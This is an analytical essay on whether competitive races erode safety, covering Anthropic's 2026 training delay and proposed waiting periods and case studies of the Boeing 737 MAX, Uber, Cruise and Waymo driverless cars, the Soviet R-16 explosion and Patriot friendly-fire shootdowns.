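- Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. The passage that StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, reproduces gives better security for the model's weights and better alignment as the main reasons, and says that no incident prompted the delay.
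- It had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect harmful requests. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei as saying that they fell short of what more capable models require.
- As an experiment, it would wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on making later models more capable.

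Anthropic was also moving more than 100 employees from the teams that build its models to safety and security work, on top of dozens it had already moved, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026).

The announcement is compatible with version 3.0, which never ruled out a pause. But it is a decision rather than a commitment, so rivals can't rely on it when they plan their own releases. Amodei hopes to influence them through what he calls a "Race to the Top", in which competition for staff rewards caution. By his account, when recruits join Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then become interested in the practice. He concedes that commercial competition also drives a race to the bottom. He also concedes that his strategy works best for the leading company, even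 though being ahead speeds up the whole field.

Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares rose by roughly 7% when the market opened that morning, so investors didn't punish the company. But one morning's trading is weak evidence, especially after a weekend of rumours that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption.

### How much time the measures buy

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, whose worked example supplied several of the figures in Gan's model, disagrees. It estimates that the training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, though it thinks this is slightly too low (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). The delay stops one training run while the rest of the company's research continues.

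The waiting period does more, provided it applies to every new model throughout the takeoff. Amodei proposes that the law should require 60 to 90 days. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, also estimated its effect:

| Waiting period | Lifland: delay to full automation of AI research | Lifland: delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Gould and Bostock: delay to superintelligence |
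|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | about 2 months (for 60–90 days) | about 3.5–5 months (for 60–90 days) | 126 days |

The effect is limited because researchers keep working with the best model they already have, which is only slightly less capable than the new one. Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's own takeoff model, so the two sets of estimates aren't independent. Lifland warns that the group's figures are medians of wide distributions.

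Häggström had likened Amodei's proposals to slowing from 90 to 50 km/h while driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), written after he read the new essay, he thought 85 would have been more accurate than 50. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether outsiders could tell a real delay from an ordinary gap between training runs, when the company uses its computers for later stages of training. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake delay.

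The estimates of lost time are of little use for judging smaller accidents. Six weeks of security work could prevent a theft or a break-in without changing when superintelligence arrives. Holding back a release also protects customers from its faults until it ships.

### Attempts to slow down together

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down on its own. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down together.

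Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to hold back their products, so companies that try to coordinate a slowdown by themselves face legal risk. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's AI company, alleging, according to the Associated Press, that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for talks about safety, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that safety work didn't need to wait for one. The suit doesn't prove there was an agreement, but the threat of such a suit gives a company's lawyers a reason to keep it from discussing release dates with a rival.

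Eleven days later, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page document calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards (Basu 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). President Trump called it "morally binding", and Amodei called it "a start". The accord has no penalties and no limit on speed, so Gan expects companies to race as fast as before. Its audits could still catch faults that a hurried company would miss.

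A speed limit set by law would avoid the antitrust problem, because companies would be obeying a rule instead of making an agreement. Amodei asks for such legislation in his November essay. Lifland supports a waiting period but doubts that a domestic slowdown can be long enough, since making the risk very small would take many years and the American lead over China is much shorter.

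## The Boeing 737 MAX

There is evidence linking competition to accidents for the Boeing 737 MAX, but not for Anthropic's policy. Two of these airliners crashed less than five months apart, killing 346 people. The most detailed account is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which draws on an estimated 600,000 pages of records and on the Indonesian and Ethiopian accident investigations. The committee's Democratic staff, who wrote it, harshly criticize both Boeing and its regulator, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

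### The A320neo and the American Airlines order

In December 2010, Boeing's European rival Airbus launched the A320neo, a version of its A320 airliner with new engines that promised up to 15% better fuel efficiency. James Albaugh, who ran Boeing's airliner business, told employees the next month that he didn't expect to put new engines on the competing 737. He thought the right answer was probably a new small aircraft towards the end of the decade.

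That spring, according to the *New York Times*, the head of American Airlines phoned Boeing's chief executive to warn him that American was about to order hundreds of aircraft from Airbus. American had bought only from Boeing for more than a decade. In July it ordered 260 aircraft from Airbus and pledged to buy 200 from Boeing, half of them 737s with new engines. Boeing launched the re-engined 737, called the 737 MAX, in August. One analyst estimated that new engines would cost about $3 billion and a new design about $10 billion. Boeing also believed it didn't have time to design a new aircraft.

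Boeing also wanted pilots of the existing 737 to be able to switch to the MAX without simulator training, which is expensive for airlines. In December 2011 it agreed to take at least $1 million off the price of each MAX it sold to Southwest Airlines if the FAA required such training. Southwest eventually had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more, so the requirement could have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million. The programme's chief engineer told the committee's staff that avoiding simulator training was a "design objective".

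### How MCAS worked

The 737 dates from the 1960s and sits low to the ground. To fit larger engines, Boeing mounted them higher and further forward, which changed how the aircraft handled at a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air). Engine thrust could then push the nose up further, towards a stall, in which the wings lose lift. In one test manoeuvre, the control column also offered less resistance than the rules required. Boeing tried adding small metal vanes to the wings, but settled on software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). It worked as follows:

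1. A sensor on the side of the fuselage measured the angle of attack. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.
2. If the reading passed a threshold that depended on speed and altitude, the flight computer moved the horizontal stabilizer, a surface at the tail, to push the nose down. The pilots didn't have to do anything to trigger this.
3. If the reading stayed high, MCAS could activate again after the pilots had corrected the first movement.
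4. To stop it completely, the pilots had to cut the electrical power to the stabilizer with two switches.

A single faulty sensor could therefore make MCAS push the nose down repeatedly. A Boeing official later told a pilots' union that the trained pilot was part of the system, so in his view MCAS didn't have a single point of failure. But most pilots didn't know that MCAS existed. On 30 March 2016, Boeing's programme leaders approved a redesign that let MCAS move the stabilizer further at low speed. Within hours, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed. The FAA officials who agreed didn't learn about the redesign until after the first crash. The committee couldn't establish whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request.

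Some Boeing employees had raised the right questions. In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation, while FAA guidance assumes that a pilot will react within four. He called the result "catastrophic". In 2015 an employee asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In June 2016 another asked what would happen if the sensor was faulty, and a colleague replied that MCAS would shut down immediately. The same week, an engineer asked whether repeated activation was a safety problem. He was told that it wasn't, except that a pilot could fight the system and over time end up badly out of trim.

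Two of these questions came from Authorized Representatives, Boeing employees who do certification work on the FAA's behalf. The committee found that neither the concerns nor the ten-second result reached the agency, and no rule required Boeing to pass them on.

The evidence of a commercial motive is strongest for how Boeing described MCAS. At a 2013 meeting, employees planned to present it to outsiders as an addition to an older system, because calling it new might have "a greater certification and training impact". Boeing replies that it repeatedly told regulators about MCAS by name and called it new. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a separate investigation, agreed that the FAA knew of the system but found that the information was too fragmented for FAA staff to recognize the implications.

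### Two crashes

On 28 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX with a newly installed faulty sensor flew from Denpasar to Jakarta. MCAS pushed the nose down until a third pilot riding in the cockpit worked out what was happening and told the crew to use the two switches. The captain reported several warnings in the maintenance log but didn't mention the switches.

The next morning a different crew took off from Jakarta in the same aircraft. MCAS activated more than 20 times, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after takeoff, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, a sensor on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 began giving false readings shortly after the aircraft left Addis Ababa. MCAS activated four times, and the aircraft crashed six minutes after takeoff, killing all 157 people on board.

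In each crash, a bad reading cascaded from the sensor to the flight computer to the tail within one aircraft, rather than from one organisation to another. The same could happen on every other MAX because they all had the same design. This is the hazard of a common-mode failure, although the sensors failed separately. People had noticed the dangerous interactions and set them aside, so the crashes weren't normal accidents by Perrow's standard.

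### The 132 days between them

Boeing sent pilots a bulletin eight days after the Lion Air crash, and the FAA issued an emergency directive the next day. Both told pilots to use an existing procedure for a runaway stabilizer, and neither mentioned MCAS. The FAA had deleted the name from its draft because it thought an unfamiliar term might confuse a crew in an emergency. Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, told the committee that this left pilots without an adequate understanding of the system. The symptoms also differed from those of an ordinary runaway stabilizer, which made the problem slower to diagnose. Boeing described MCAS to airlines on 10 November, after many had asked for more information.

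In December the FAA estimated that, without a fix, the MAX fleet could have 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, killing more than 2,900 people. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, saying it didn't have the data to justify a grounding. Its head of aviation safety, Ali Bahrami, later told the committee's staff that what the agency learned after the first crash hadn't raised serious concerns for him, because the design relied on pilots to intervene. He also said he wasn't familiar with the details of the estimate.

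A rough calculation suggests how waiting could have seemed tolerable. Suppose the fleet flies for 30 years (an invented figure) and the 15 crashes are spread evenly, or one every two years. In late November, a Boeing official told the pilots' union that a fix might take about six weeks. The expected number of crashes in six weeks is about 0.06. Over the roughly three months from that estimate to the second crash, it is about 0.12, or 24 expected deaths. Each short extension adds little risk, but the risk accumulates, and Boeing's fix was still unfinished in September 2020. The FAA didn't give this as its reasoning, and a regulator could reasonably consider even a 6% chance of losing an airliner far too high.

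By February 2019, the FAA had found in an internal review that Boeing had complied with the rules, though the agency had doubts about some of the assumptions. On 1 March, nine days before the Ethiopian flight crashed, the FAA questioned Boeing's proposal that pilots need only read about MCAS.

### The grounding

China, the European Union and Canada grounded the MAX before the FAA did on 13 March. The plane was still grounded 18 months later, when the committee published its findings. By January 2020, Boeing estimated the cost of the crashes at nearly $19 billion. Before the pandemic, Southwest was reportedly losing $67,000 a day on each of its 34 grounded aircraft.

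These figures complicate the argument that competitors take risks because others bear the damage. In the terms of the two-firm game, if skipping precautions gained Boeing the $400 million it stood to lose to Southwest, and an accident cost Boeing itself $19 billion, an added risk of just over two percentage points would have made the precautions worthwhile. The true gain was larger, because easy training also helped Boeing compete with Airbus. Still, Boeing seems to have badly underestimated the danger as well as passing some of it on to others, and liability gives a company little reason to prevent an accident it doesn't expect.

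Foreign regulators grounded the MAX without waiting for the FAA, which had certified it. Trust was also low inside the FAA. In a draft survey of its safety staff from February 2020, 49% of respondents believed that safety concerns would not be addressed, and 34% cited fear of retribution as a reason employees don't report them. Without a comparable survey from before the crashes, we can't tell how much the crashes contributed to this distrust, but some of it predated them. In an earlier dispute over whether debris from a failed engine could cut the MAX's rudder cable, FAA managers overruled at least 18 of the agency's own officials.

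Boeing corrected the immediate fault. It planned for MCAS to use both sensors and to stop activating repeatedly, and in January 2020 it recommended the simulator training it had spent years avoiding. Changing how the FAA certifies aircraft was harder. Both Boeing and the FAA suggested that the certification had followed the rules, which the committee took as evidence that the rules had failed.

### Normalization of deviance

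The idea of normalization of deviance comes from the sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven astronauts. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) recounts that engineers had seen hot gas damage the O-rings, the rubber seals in the booster rockets, on earlier flights. Each time a shuttle returned safely, the damage seemed more acceptable. The night before the launch, engineers at the contractor Morton Thiokol warned that the seals could fail in the cold. By then the burden of proof had reversed, and they had to show that the launch was unsafe. NASA managers, who sincerely believed that the launch was safe, overruled them.

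The 737 MAX fits this pattern only partly. Boeing employees dismissed most of the warnings about MCAS before the aircraft had carried any passengers, so there was no long run of harmless failures to reassure them. A better example is the alert that tells pilots when the two sensors disagree. In August 2017 Boeing told its supplier that this required alert didn't work on most of the fleet, but planned to wait until 2020 to fix it. Boeing had delivered about 200 aircraft with the faulty alert by the time of the Lion Air crash.

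Some evidence suggests that Boeing also made more deliberate choices. Its chief technical pilot bragged to a colleague that he saved the company "a sick amount" of money by talking airlines out of simulator training. Barkett and colleagues contrast normalization with the "amoral calculator" model, in which managers knowingly weigh the consequences of breaking a safety norm. Some of Boeing's conduct seems closer to that model, though the pilot may also have believed that the training was unnecessary.

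### From Boeing to AI companies

Barkett and colleagues argue that AI companies could complete all their safety procedures and still drift towards disaster. They identify four mechanisms in Challenger, Three Mile Island and the 737 MAX, and think all four are now at work in AI:

| Mechanism | Example from the 737 MAX | What Barkett and colleagues see in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Production pressure | Boeing was racing the A320neo | Companies and countries compete, and people who want to delay a release have to justify it |
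| False assurance from past success | Boeing relied on five decades of experience with the 737 | Developers treat good test scores and uneventful releases as evidence of safety |
| Structural secrecy, in which information doesn't reach those who could act on it | FAA staff who approved the manual didn't know about the redesign | Safety teams' concerns may not reach the people who decide on releases |
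| Erosion of independent oversight | Boeing employees did much of the certification work | Companies write, run and enforce their own safety tests |

This list of dangers is plausible, but it doesn't show how likely a disaster is. All three cases are disasters, chosen because investigators had documented them so thoroughly. Organisations that never had a disaster may also have had tight schedules and poor communication. High-reliability research has the opposite problem, since it mostly studies successes. Barkett and colleagues accept that their cases show how the mechanisms work but not how often they end in failure.

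They do suggest a way to test the theory. Changes to AI companies' safety policies should follow new information about safety if the companies are learning, but should follow competitive events and become more permissive if deviance is becoming normal. Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite, which cited competition, looks like deviance becoming normal. Its delay in November, for which Amodei gave security and alignment as the main reasons, looks more like learning. Telling which pattern dominates would require the policy histories of many companies.

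The comparison is also weaker because aviation had three things that AI agents mostly lack. The first is a certifier. The FAA must approve an airliner before delivery, whereas AI developers mostly judge their own systems. Barkett and colleagues call AI oversight "embryonic" but also describe its erosion as perhaps the most advanced of the four mechanisms. These claims are hard to reconcile, because oversight that barely exists can't erode much. The problem in AI is mainly to build an independent regulator, rather than to restore the independence of an existing one, as in aviation.

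The MAX also had a fixed design. Every aircraft had the same flight software, so regulators knew which ones to ground. A developer can change the model behind an AI agent at any time, and a customer can connect it to tools that nobody tested it with. This flexibility makes repairs faster but earlier tests less informative. Boeing had a similar problem on a smaller scale when it redesigned MCAS in 2016 without repeating its failure analysis. There is also no settled standard for a safe agent, which makes it harder to say what counts as deviance.

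Finally, aviation had public accident investigation. Indonesian investigators published their final report within a year of the Lion Air crash. Barkett and colleagues want a similar body for AI, modelled on the US National Transportation Safety Board, which is independent of the FAA and the industry and publishes its findings in full. They also propose anonymous, no-fault reporting of incidents. Both measures would make it harder for a company to keep warnings to itself. But when the Ethiopian flight took off, investigators were already working on the Lion Air crash, and the FAA had its estimate of 15 more crashes and the power to ground the fleet.

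## Driverless cars at Uber, Cruise and Waymo

Driverless cars are the closest precedent for the competitive deployment of AI agents, because rival companies put unfinished autonomous systems onto public streets at about the same time. Uber and Cruise each had one notorious accident and later left the business. Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, now gives more than half a million rides a week.

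### Uber's crash in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo SUV running Uber's own driving software, with one employee behind the wheel to take over if necessary. In the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), investigators from the US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data:

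| Seconds before impact | What the software did |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detected an object by radar and classified it as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | Reclassified it as "other" and predicted that it would stay still |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switched several times between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | Classified it as a bicycle, first stationary and then travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Classified it as "other", partly in the car's lane, and planned to steer around it |
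| 1.2 | Classified it as a bicycle in the car's path, registered an emergency and began a one-second wait |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and planned to slow the car gently |

Whenever the software changed an object's classification, it discarded the record of where that object had been. Herzberg was walking steadily towards the car's lane, but after most of these changes the software treated her as a new object that wasn't moving. It could predict that someone would cross the road outside a crosswalk only if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian, which it never did with her. The sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software didn't register any danger until 4.4 seconds later.

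Uber built in the one-second wait because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. In an emergency, the software used that second to check the hazard, without alerting the operator. It then braked as hard as its limits allowed only if this would prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded the alert and slowed the car gradually, even if braking hard would have made the crash less severe.

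Uber had also set up the car so that Volvo's automatic emergency braking switched off whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. In Volvo's simulations, its system avoided Herzberg in 17 of 20 variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Uber could have fixed both problems earlier. After the crash it changed its radar frequencies, worked out with Volvo which system should have priority, and left the Volvo system on.

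That left the operator to prevent the crash, but she was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving, and 23 times in the last three minutes. The NTSB judged that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react, and named her distraction as the probable cause.

It also faulted Uber's supervision of her. A camera in the car faced the operator, but the investigators found no evidence that anyone at Uber had looked at her recordings before the crash. She had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode, and people are bad at watching for failures in a machine that rarely fails, a problem called automation complacency. Uber had reason to know about this problem, because in the ten months to February 2018 it caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy and dismissed nine of them, even though it checked recordings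 only occasionally. Until autumn 2017, a second employee sat beside the driver. Uber then gave both jobs to one person, which let it put more cars on the road.

### Was Uber racing?

In 2016 Travis Kalanick, then Uber's chief executive, said that if a rival developed driverless cars first and offered a cheaper or better service, "then Uber is no longer a thing" (Fortune, 2016). Uber was far behind Waymo. *Uber's self-driving cars were struggling before Arizona crash* (Wakabayshi, 2018) reports that Waymo's cars averaged nearly 5,600 miles in California before a driver had to take over, while Uber was struggling to reach its target of 13 miles in Arizona. The gap is too large to dismiss, but the figures come from different roads. The NTSB also notes the criticism that a developer can improve such figures by letting the software keep driving in riskier situations.

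Business Insider interviewed seven current and former Uber employees in 2018 and read internal emails. The employees described pressure to catch up with competitors. They said managers feared that Uber's new chief executive would cancel the lagging project and wanted to impress him with a smooth demonstration ride. In November 2017 a member of the product team asked for no more than one "bad experience" per ride at a planned public demonstration. Two days later, engineers announced that they were turning off emergency manoeuvres such as hard braking.

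The engineers' email gave a safety reason for disabling the brakes. They thought that sudden moves could startle other drivers, and that the operator would already have taken over in a real emergency. An employee pointed out that gentler responses might also make the ride smoother, but this only raises a suspicion about motive and isn't evidence of one. None of the NTSB's 19 findings mentions competition. Competition has a more direct link to Uber's removal of the second operator. This doubled the miles that Uber could log with the same two employees, according to Business Insider's *Uber removed the second backup driver from its self-driving cars*, and some staff earned bonuses for reaching milestones quickly. Uber later conceded that some of its measures of progress had created "perverse incentives".

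Uber also had warnings. In December 2016 its cars ran red lights in San Francisco, and the company blamed a human driver until it emerged that the software was at fault (Morris, 2018, *At Uber, Troubling Signs Were Rampant Long Before a Fatal Self-Driving Crash*). Days before Herzberg's death, a manager named Robbie Miller emailed senior colleagues that the cars were "routinely in accidents resulting in damage", and that a car had been damaged nearly every other day in February. *Uber Reportedly Warned of Self-Driving Car Crashes Before April Fatality* (Sherman, 2018) quotes the email, although its headline has the wrong month. Uber's records list far fewer accidents, with 37 crashes and incidents in autonomous mode over about 18 months. In 33 of them, another vehicle had hit the Uber car. Miller may have been counting minor damage, or accidents under manual control, that the records left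 out.

Uber stopped all testing on public roads the next day. It resumed nine months later on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph, with two people in each car and a camera system that sounded a chime when the driver looked away. It also set up a separate safety department and removed the one-second wait. These changes addressed both the fault and the way the company worked, though some employees told Business Insider that the underlying culture hadn't changed.

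Uber sold the unit to Aurora, another self-driving company, in December 2020 (Chapman and Hull, 2020, *Uber sells self-driving vehicle unit to Aurora*). By then the unit was losing roughly $500 million a year, according to The Irish Times' *Uber sells self-driving car division to Aurora Innovation*. The crash had delayed Uber while Waymo and General Motors (GM) carried on testing, but the financial losses might have ended the project anyway.

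### Cruise in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and fled. The collision threw her in front of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a GM subsidiary, and that car hit her too, an impact Cruise calls unavoidable. The car stopped and then started moving again with her stuck underneath, as Luu recounts in notes on the later investigation. According to Cruise, the software had mistaken a frontal collision for a side impact, so the car pulled forward about 20 feet and dragged her along. Pulling over after a glancing blow gets a car out of traffic, but here the software's mistake added to her injuries.

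Cruise staff then met regulators and officials and played, or tried to play, a video that showed the dragging. Nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging aloud, and transmission problems kept some viewers from seeing that part of the video. These findings, quoted in ITS International's *Cruise says it 'fell woefully short' in aftermath of October 2023 collision*, come from Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise and GM had hired. The firm blamed poor leadership, a "myopic focus" on reputation and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators, but didn't find that Cruise had set out to deceive anyone.

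Smith (2024), a law scholar, points out that Quinn Emanuel's clients include both Cruise and GM, and that its report covers Cruise's internal discussions at length but none of GM's. In a November 2024 agreement with the US Department of Justice, Cruise admitted filing a false report to influence a federal investigation of the crash and agreed to pay $500,000. That admission is hard to reconcile with an account in which bad video links and confusion were mostly to blame.

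The accident seriously injured one person. Cruise's concealment did a different kind of harm, though it injured nobody directly. Cruise's other cars ran similar software, and the concealment delayed everyone outside the company, including regulators, in learning of the danger. Cruise kept carrying passengers until 24 October, when California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended its driverless permits, saying that the cars weren't safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. SiliconANGLE's *No intentional deception found in Cruise’s handling of October accident* (2024) notes that the state's utilities commission also suspended a permit. Cruise halted its driverless service across the country, and in November it recalled 950 cars to change how they respond after a collision.

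GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024, citing the time and money needed to expand and an increasingly competitive market. The claim that competition caused the accident is only an inference, but it is plausible, because Cruise was competing with Waymo for passengers in the same city and so had more to lose from bad publicity.

### Waymo and the San Francisco blackout

Waymo's failure in December 2025 was closer to the cascades in the threat model, because it began in somebody else's system. On Saturday 20 December, a fire at a substation owned by the utility PG&E cut the power to nearly a third of San Francisco and put hundreds of traffic signals out of action, as described in eWeek's *Waymo to Update Robotaxi Software After SF Blackout Exposes Navigation Gaps* (2025). The failure then spread as follows:

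1. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go.
2. With so many signals dark at once, the requests arrived faster than staff could answer them.
3. Cars waiting for an answer stood still in streets that were already congested.
4. Some of the stalled robotaxis blocked other robotaxis, according to a commentary published by Stanford CIS, the Center for Internet and Society at Stanford Law School. Clearing the jam could mean moving particular cars first, which is hard for a system that treats each car as independent.

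A hypothetical example shows how suddenly this can happen. If staff can answer ten requests a minute and eight arrive, the wait is short. If twelve arrive, the queue grows by two a minute, and after an hour a car joining it waits 12 minutes. A 50% increase in requests is enough to remove the slack that kept the cars and the remote staff loosely coupled.

The first three steps rest largely on Waymo's (2025) account, which adds that its cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. This makes it unlikely that the software simply couldn't handle a dark signal, but judging the failure would also require knowing how many cars stalled and how long they waited. Waymo concedes only that delays "in some cases" added to congestion, while *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) described cars freezing mid-ride across the city. The blackout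 also knocked out cellular networks, according to *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (Axios, 2025), so some cars may have had trouble reaching the remote staff. This could have contributed to the delays along with the backlog.

Waymo suspended its service that evening and resumed it on Sunday afternoon, Mission Local (2025) reported. During the blackout, it instructed its cars to pull over and park, then returned them to their depots in waves. Afterwards, it began updating its fleet's software to give the cars more information about regional outages, according to Smart Cities Dive.

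These accounts contain no claim that pressure from a rival caused Waymo's failure. Waymo explains that it introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution during its early deployment and was now adapting them to a larger fleet. The safeguard worked for a small number of cars but became a bottleneck as the fleet grew. Every car also depended on the same pool of staff, so the blackout exposed a common-mode weakness that no test of a single car would have revealed. Axios raised the more serious possibility that hundreds of frozen cars could block the streets after an earthquake or during a fire.

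### Freeways and the crash record

On 11 November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several had entered a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says there were no injuries or collisions. It then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year, but its cars kept running in cities. By the end of the month it had also issued two safety recalls, one of them without a fix yet, according to the car news site Carscoops.

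Waymo's overall safety record is nevertheless much better than that of human drivers. Over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, its cars had 82% fewer crashes causing injury than comparable human drivers, as *Fortune* reported in November. On these figures, the expansion of driverless cars prevents injuries, though a count of their accidents alone would make it look like a growing danger.

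The record is less informative about rare events. The United States has roughly 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles driven, so human drivers would have about three deaths over the same distance, which is too few for a reliable comparison. A common-mode failure could also go undetected despite a long good record, like the shared flaw in the 100-firm example. A count of injury crashes also leaves out cases where a car blocks a fire engine without touching anyone.

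### What made the correction possible

Failures on public roads helped remove two competitors, Uber and Cruise, and slowed deployment for years, which is evidence against the idea that a race simply continues after an accident. But they didn't stop the technology, and Waymo expanded with a better safety record than the drivers it replaced. Waymo had started in 2009, six years before Uber set up its self-driving unit, so the company with the most time also did best. This fits the early race models, in which a comfortable lead allows more caution. However, three companies are too few to test those models, and Waymo also had a rich parent that kept funding it.

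Visible harm was the first thing that made correction possible. Police reached Herzberg six minutes after the crash, the car had recorded every step of the failure, and everybody could see that it was Uber's. Warnings about smaller problems had much less effect. Miller's email about regular damage led to no known change before the crash, and Uber hadn't restored the second operator after employees objected to solo driving.

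Officials could restrict driverless cars by withdrawing permission to operate them. California could suspend Cruise altogether and later keep Waymo off freeways without restricting its city service. Arizona required no application to test with a person in the car, but its governor still suspended Uber's testing eight days after Herzberg's death. Local control is weaker when companies can move elsewhere. When California stopped Uber's tests after the red-light incidents, Uber took its cars to Arizona. The NTSB named Arizona's insufficient oversight as a factor in the crash, and 20 months after the crash the state still had no process for reviewing safety plans before testing began. A company whose AI agents run in a distant data centre can move more easily than Uber did, because it has no cars to transport.

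Mandatory reporting mattered because companies disclose little voluntarily. At the time of the NTSB's report, 62 developers held permits to test in California, but only 16 had sent the federal road safety agency, NHTSA, a voluntary assessment of their own safety. In 2021 NHTSA began requiring companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles. Cruise was not candid at first despite the order, but Smith notes that its 30-day report to the agency did mention the dragging, and because Cruise had to report, prosecutors had a false document to act on. No such rule had required Boeing to pass its employees' doubts about MCAS on to the FAA.

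## Military races: the R-16 explosion, the Patriot shootdowns and AI agents

California could take Cruise's cars off the road, and federal rules required the company to report its crash. Nobody has that power over states competing for military advantage, and a state can keep its accidents secret, as the Soviet Union did in 1960 after an R-16 missile exploded on its launch pad and killed dozens of people.

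### The R-16 explosion

The R-16 was an intercontinental missile that the Soviet Union wanted as an answer to the American Atlas. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *The Nedelin Disaster*, the target for its first launch was July 1961. Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, who commanded the Soviet missile forces, moved this up to 7 November 1960, the anniversary of the Bolshevik Revolution. RussianSpaceWeb's *Nedelin's disaster* reconstructs what followed from eyewitness accounts and documents that came out decades later:

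1. Crews put the missile on the pad on 21 October, with many technical problems unsolved, and fuelled it on the 23rd. About 150 people stayed at the pad, including Nedelin, although everyone inessential was supposed to leave.
2. Fuel began to leak at more than 140 drops a minute. Managers judged this acceptable.
3. A faulty control panel then burst the wrong set of seals, and the missile could now stay fuelled for only two days. There was no procedure for draining it, and a drained missile would have been useless for another attempt. The head of the test range later claimed that his team had proposed draining it anyway and that the proposal was refused.
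4. On 24 October, technicians ran tests and launch preparations at the same time. The Kremlin reportedly phoned at least twice to ask when the missile would fly. After another delay, Nedelin went to the pad and sat within 20 metres of the missile.
5. Technicians had left a sequencing switch in its post-launch position. Someone reset it after the batteries were already on, and on its way back to zero the switch triggered the second-stage engine. The flame burst the fuel tank directly below, with an estimated 250 people around the missile.

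The first official list of casualties of the R-16 explosion had 74 dead and 49 injured. Sixteen of the injured died later and searchers found two more bodies, bringing the total to 92. A Russian state commission counted 78 dead in 1994. In 2010 the Russian space agency put the toll at 126 but said the true number could be between 60 and 150.

Soviet newspapers announced that Nedelin had died in a plane crash, and officials advised the other victims' families to tell the same story. At first, officials wouldn't tell the local hospital which chemical had poisoned its patients. An Italian news agency reported the explosion within seven weeks, but the Soviet press didn't admit it until 1989.

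Rivalry with the United States explains why the missile mattered, but only partly explains the deadline. The date was ceremonial, and Nedelin and the chief designer wanted to give Khrushchev a present. The most direct evidence linking the rivalry to a safety decision is a secondhand report that Nedelin, when he heard the proposals to drain the missile, shouted that a nuclear war would leave no chance for such things.

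The investigators blamed overconfident managers and a design flaw in the control system. They recommended more tests and better safety measures, and wanted launches to resume in November. The R-16 first flew successfully on 2 February 1961, five months before the original target date. The accident killed the head of the missile forces but hardly slowed the programme. By contrast, Uber stopped testing on public roads for nine months after one death.

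### The Patriot shootdowns

The Patriot accidents happened in a war rather than a technology race. The Patriot is an American air-defence system that tracks targets by radar and fires missiles at them. During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft. One was a British Tornado, whose two crew members died (The Register, *Patriot missile*, 2004). The other was a US Navy fighter, whose pilot was killed.

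The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that the Patriot system had classified one aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars and the other as a ballistic missile. In a third incident, the pilot of an American aircraft mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and attacked it. Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths* reports that the battery had mistakenly tracked the aircraft before the attack.

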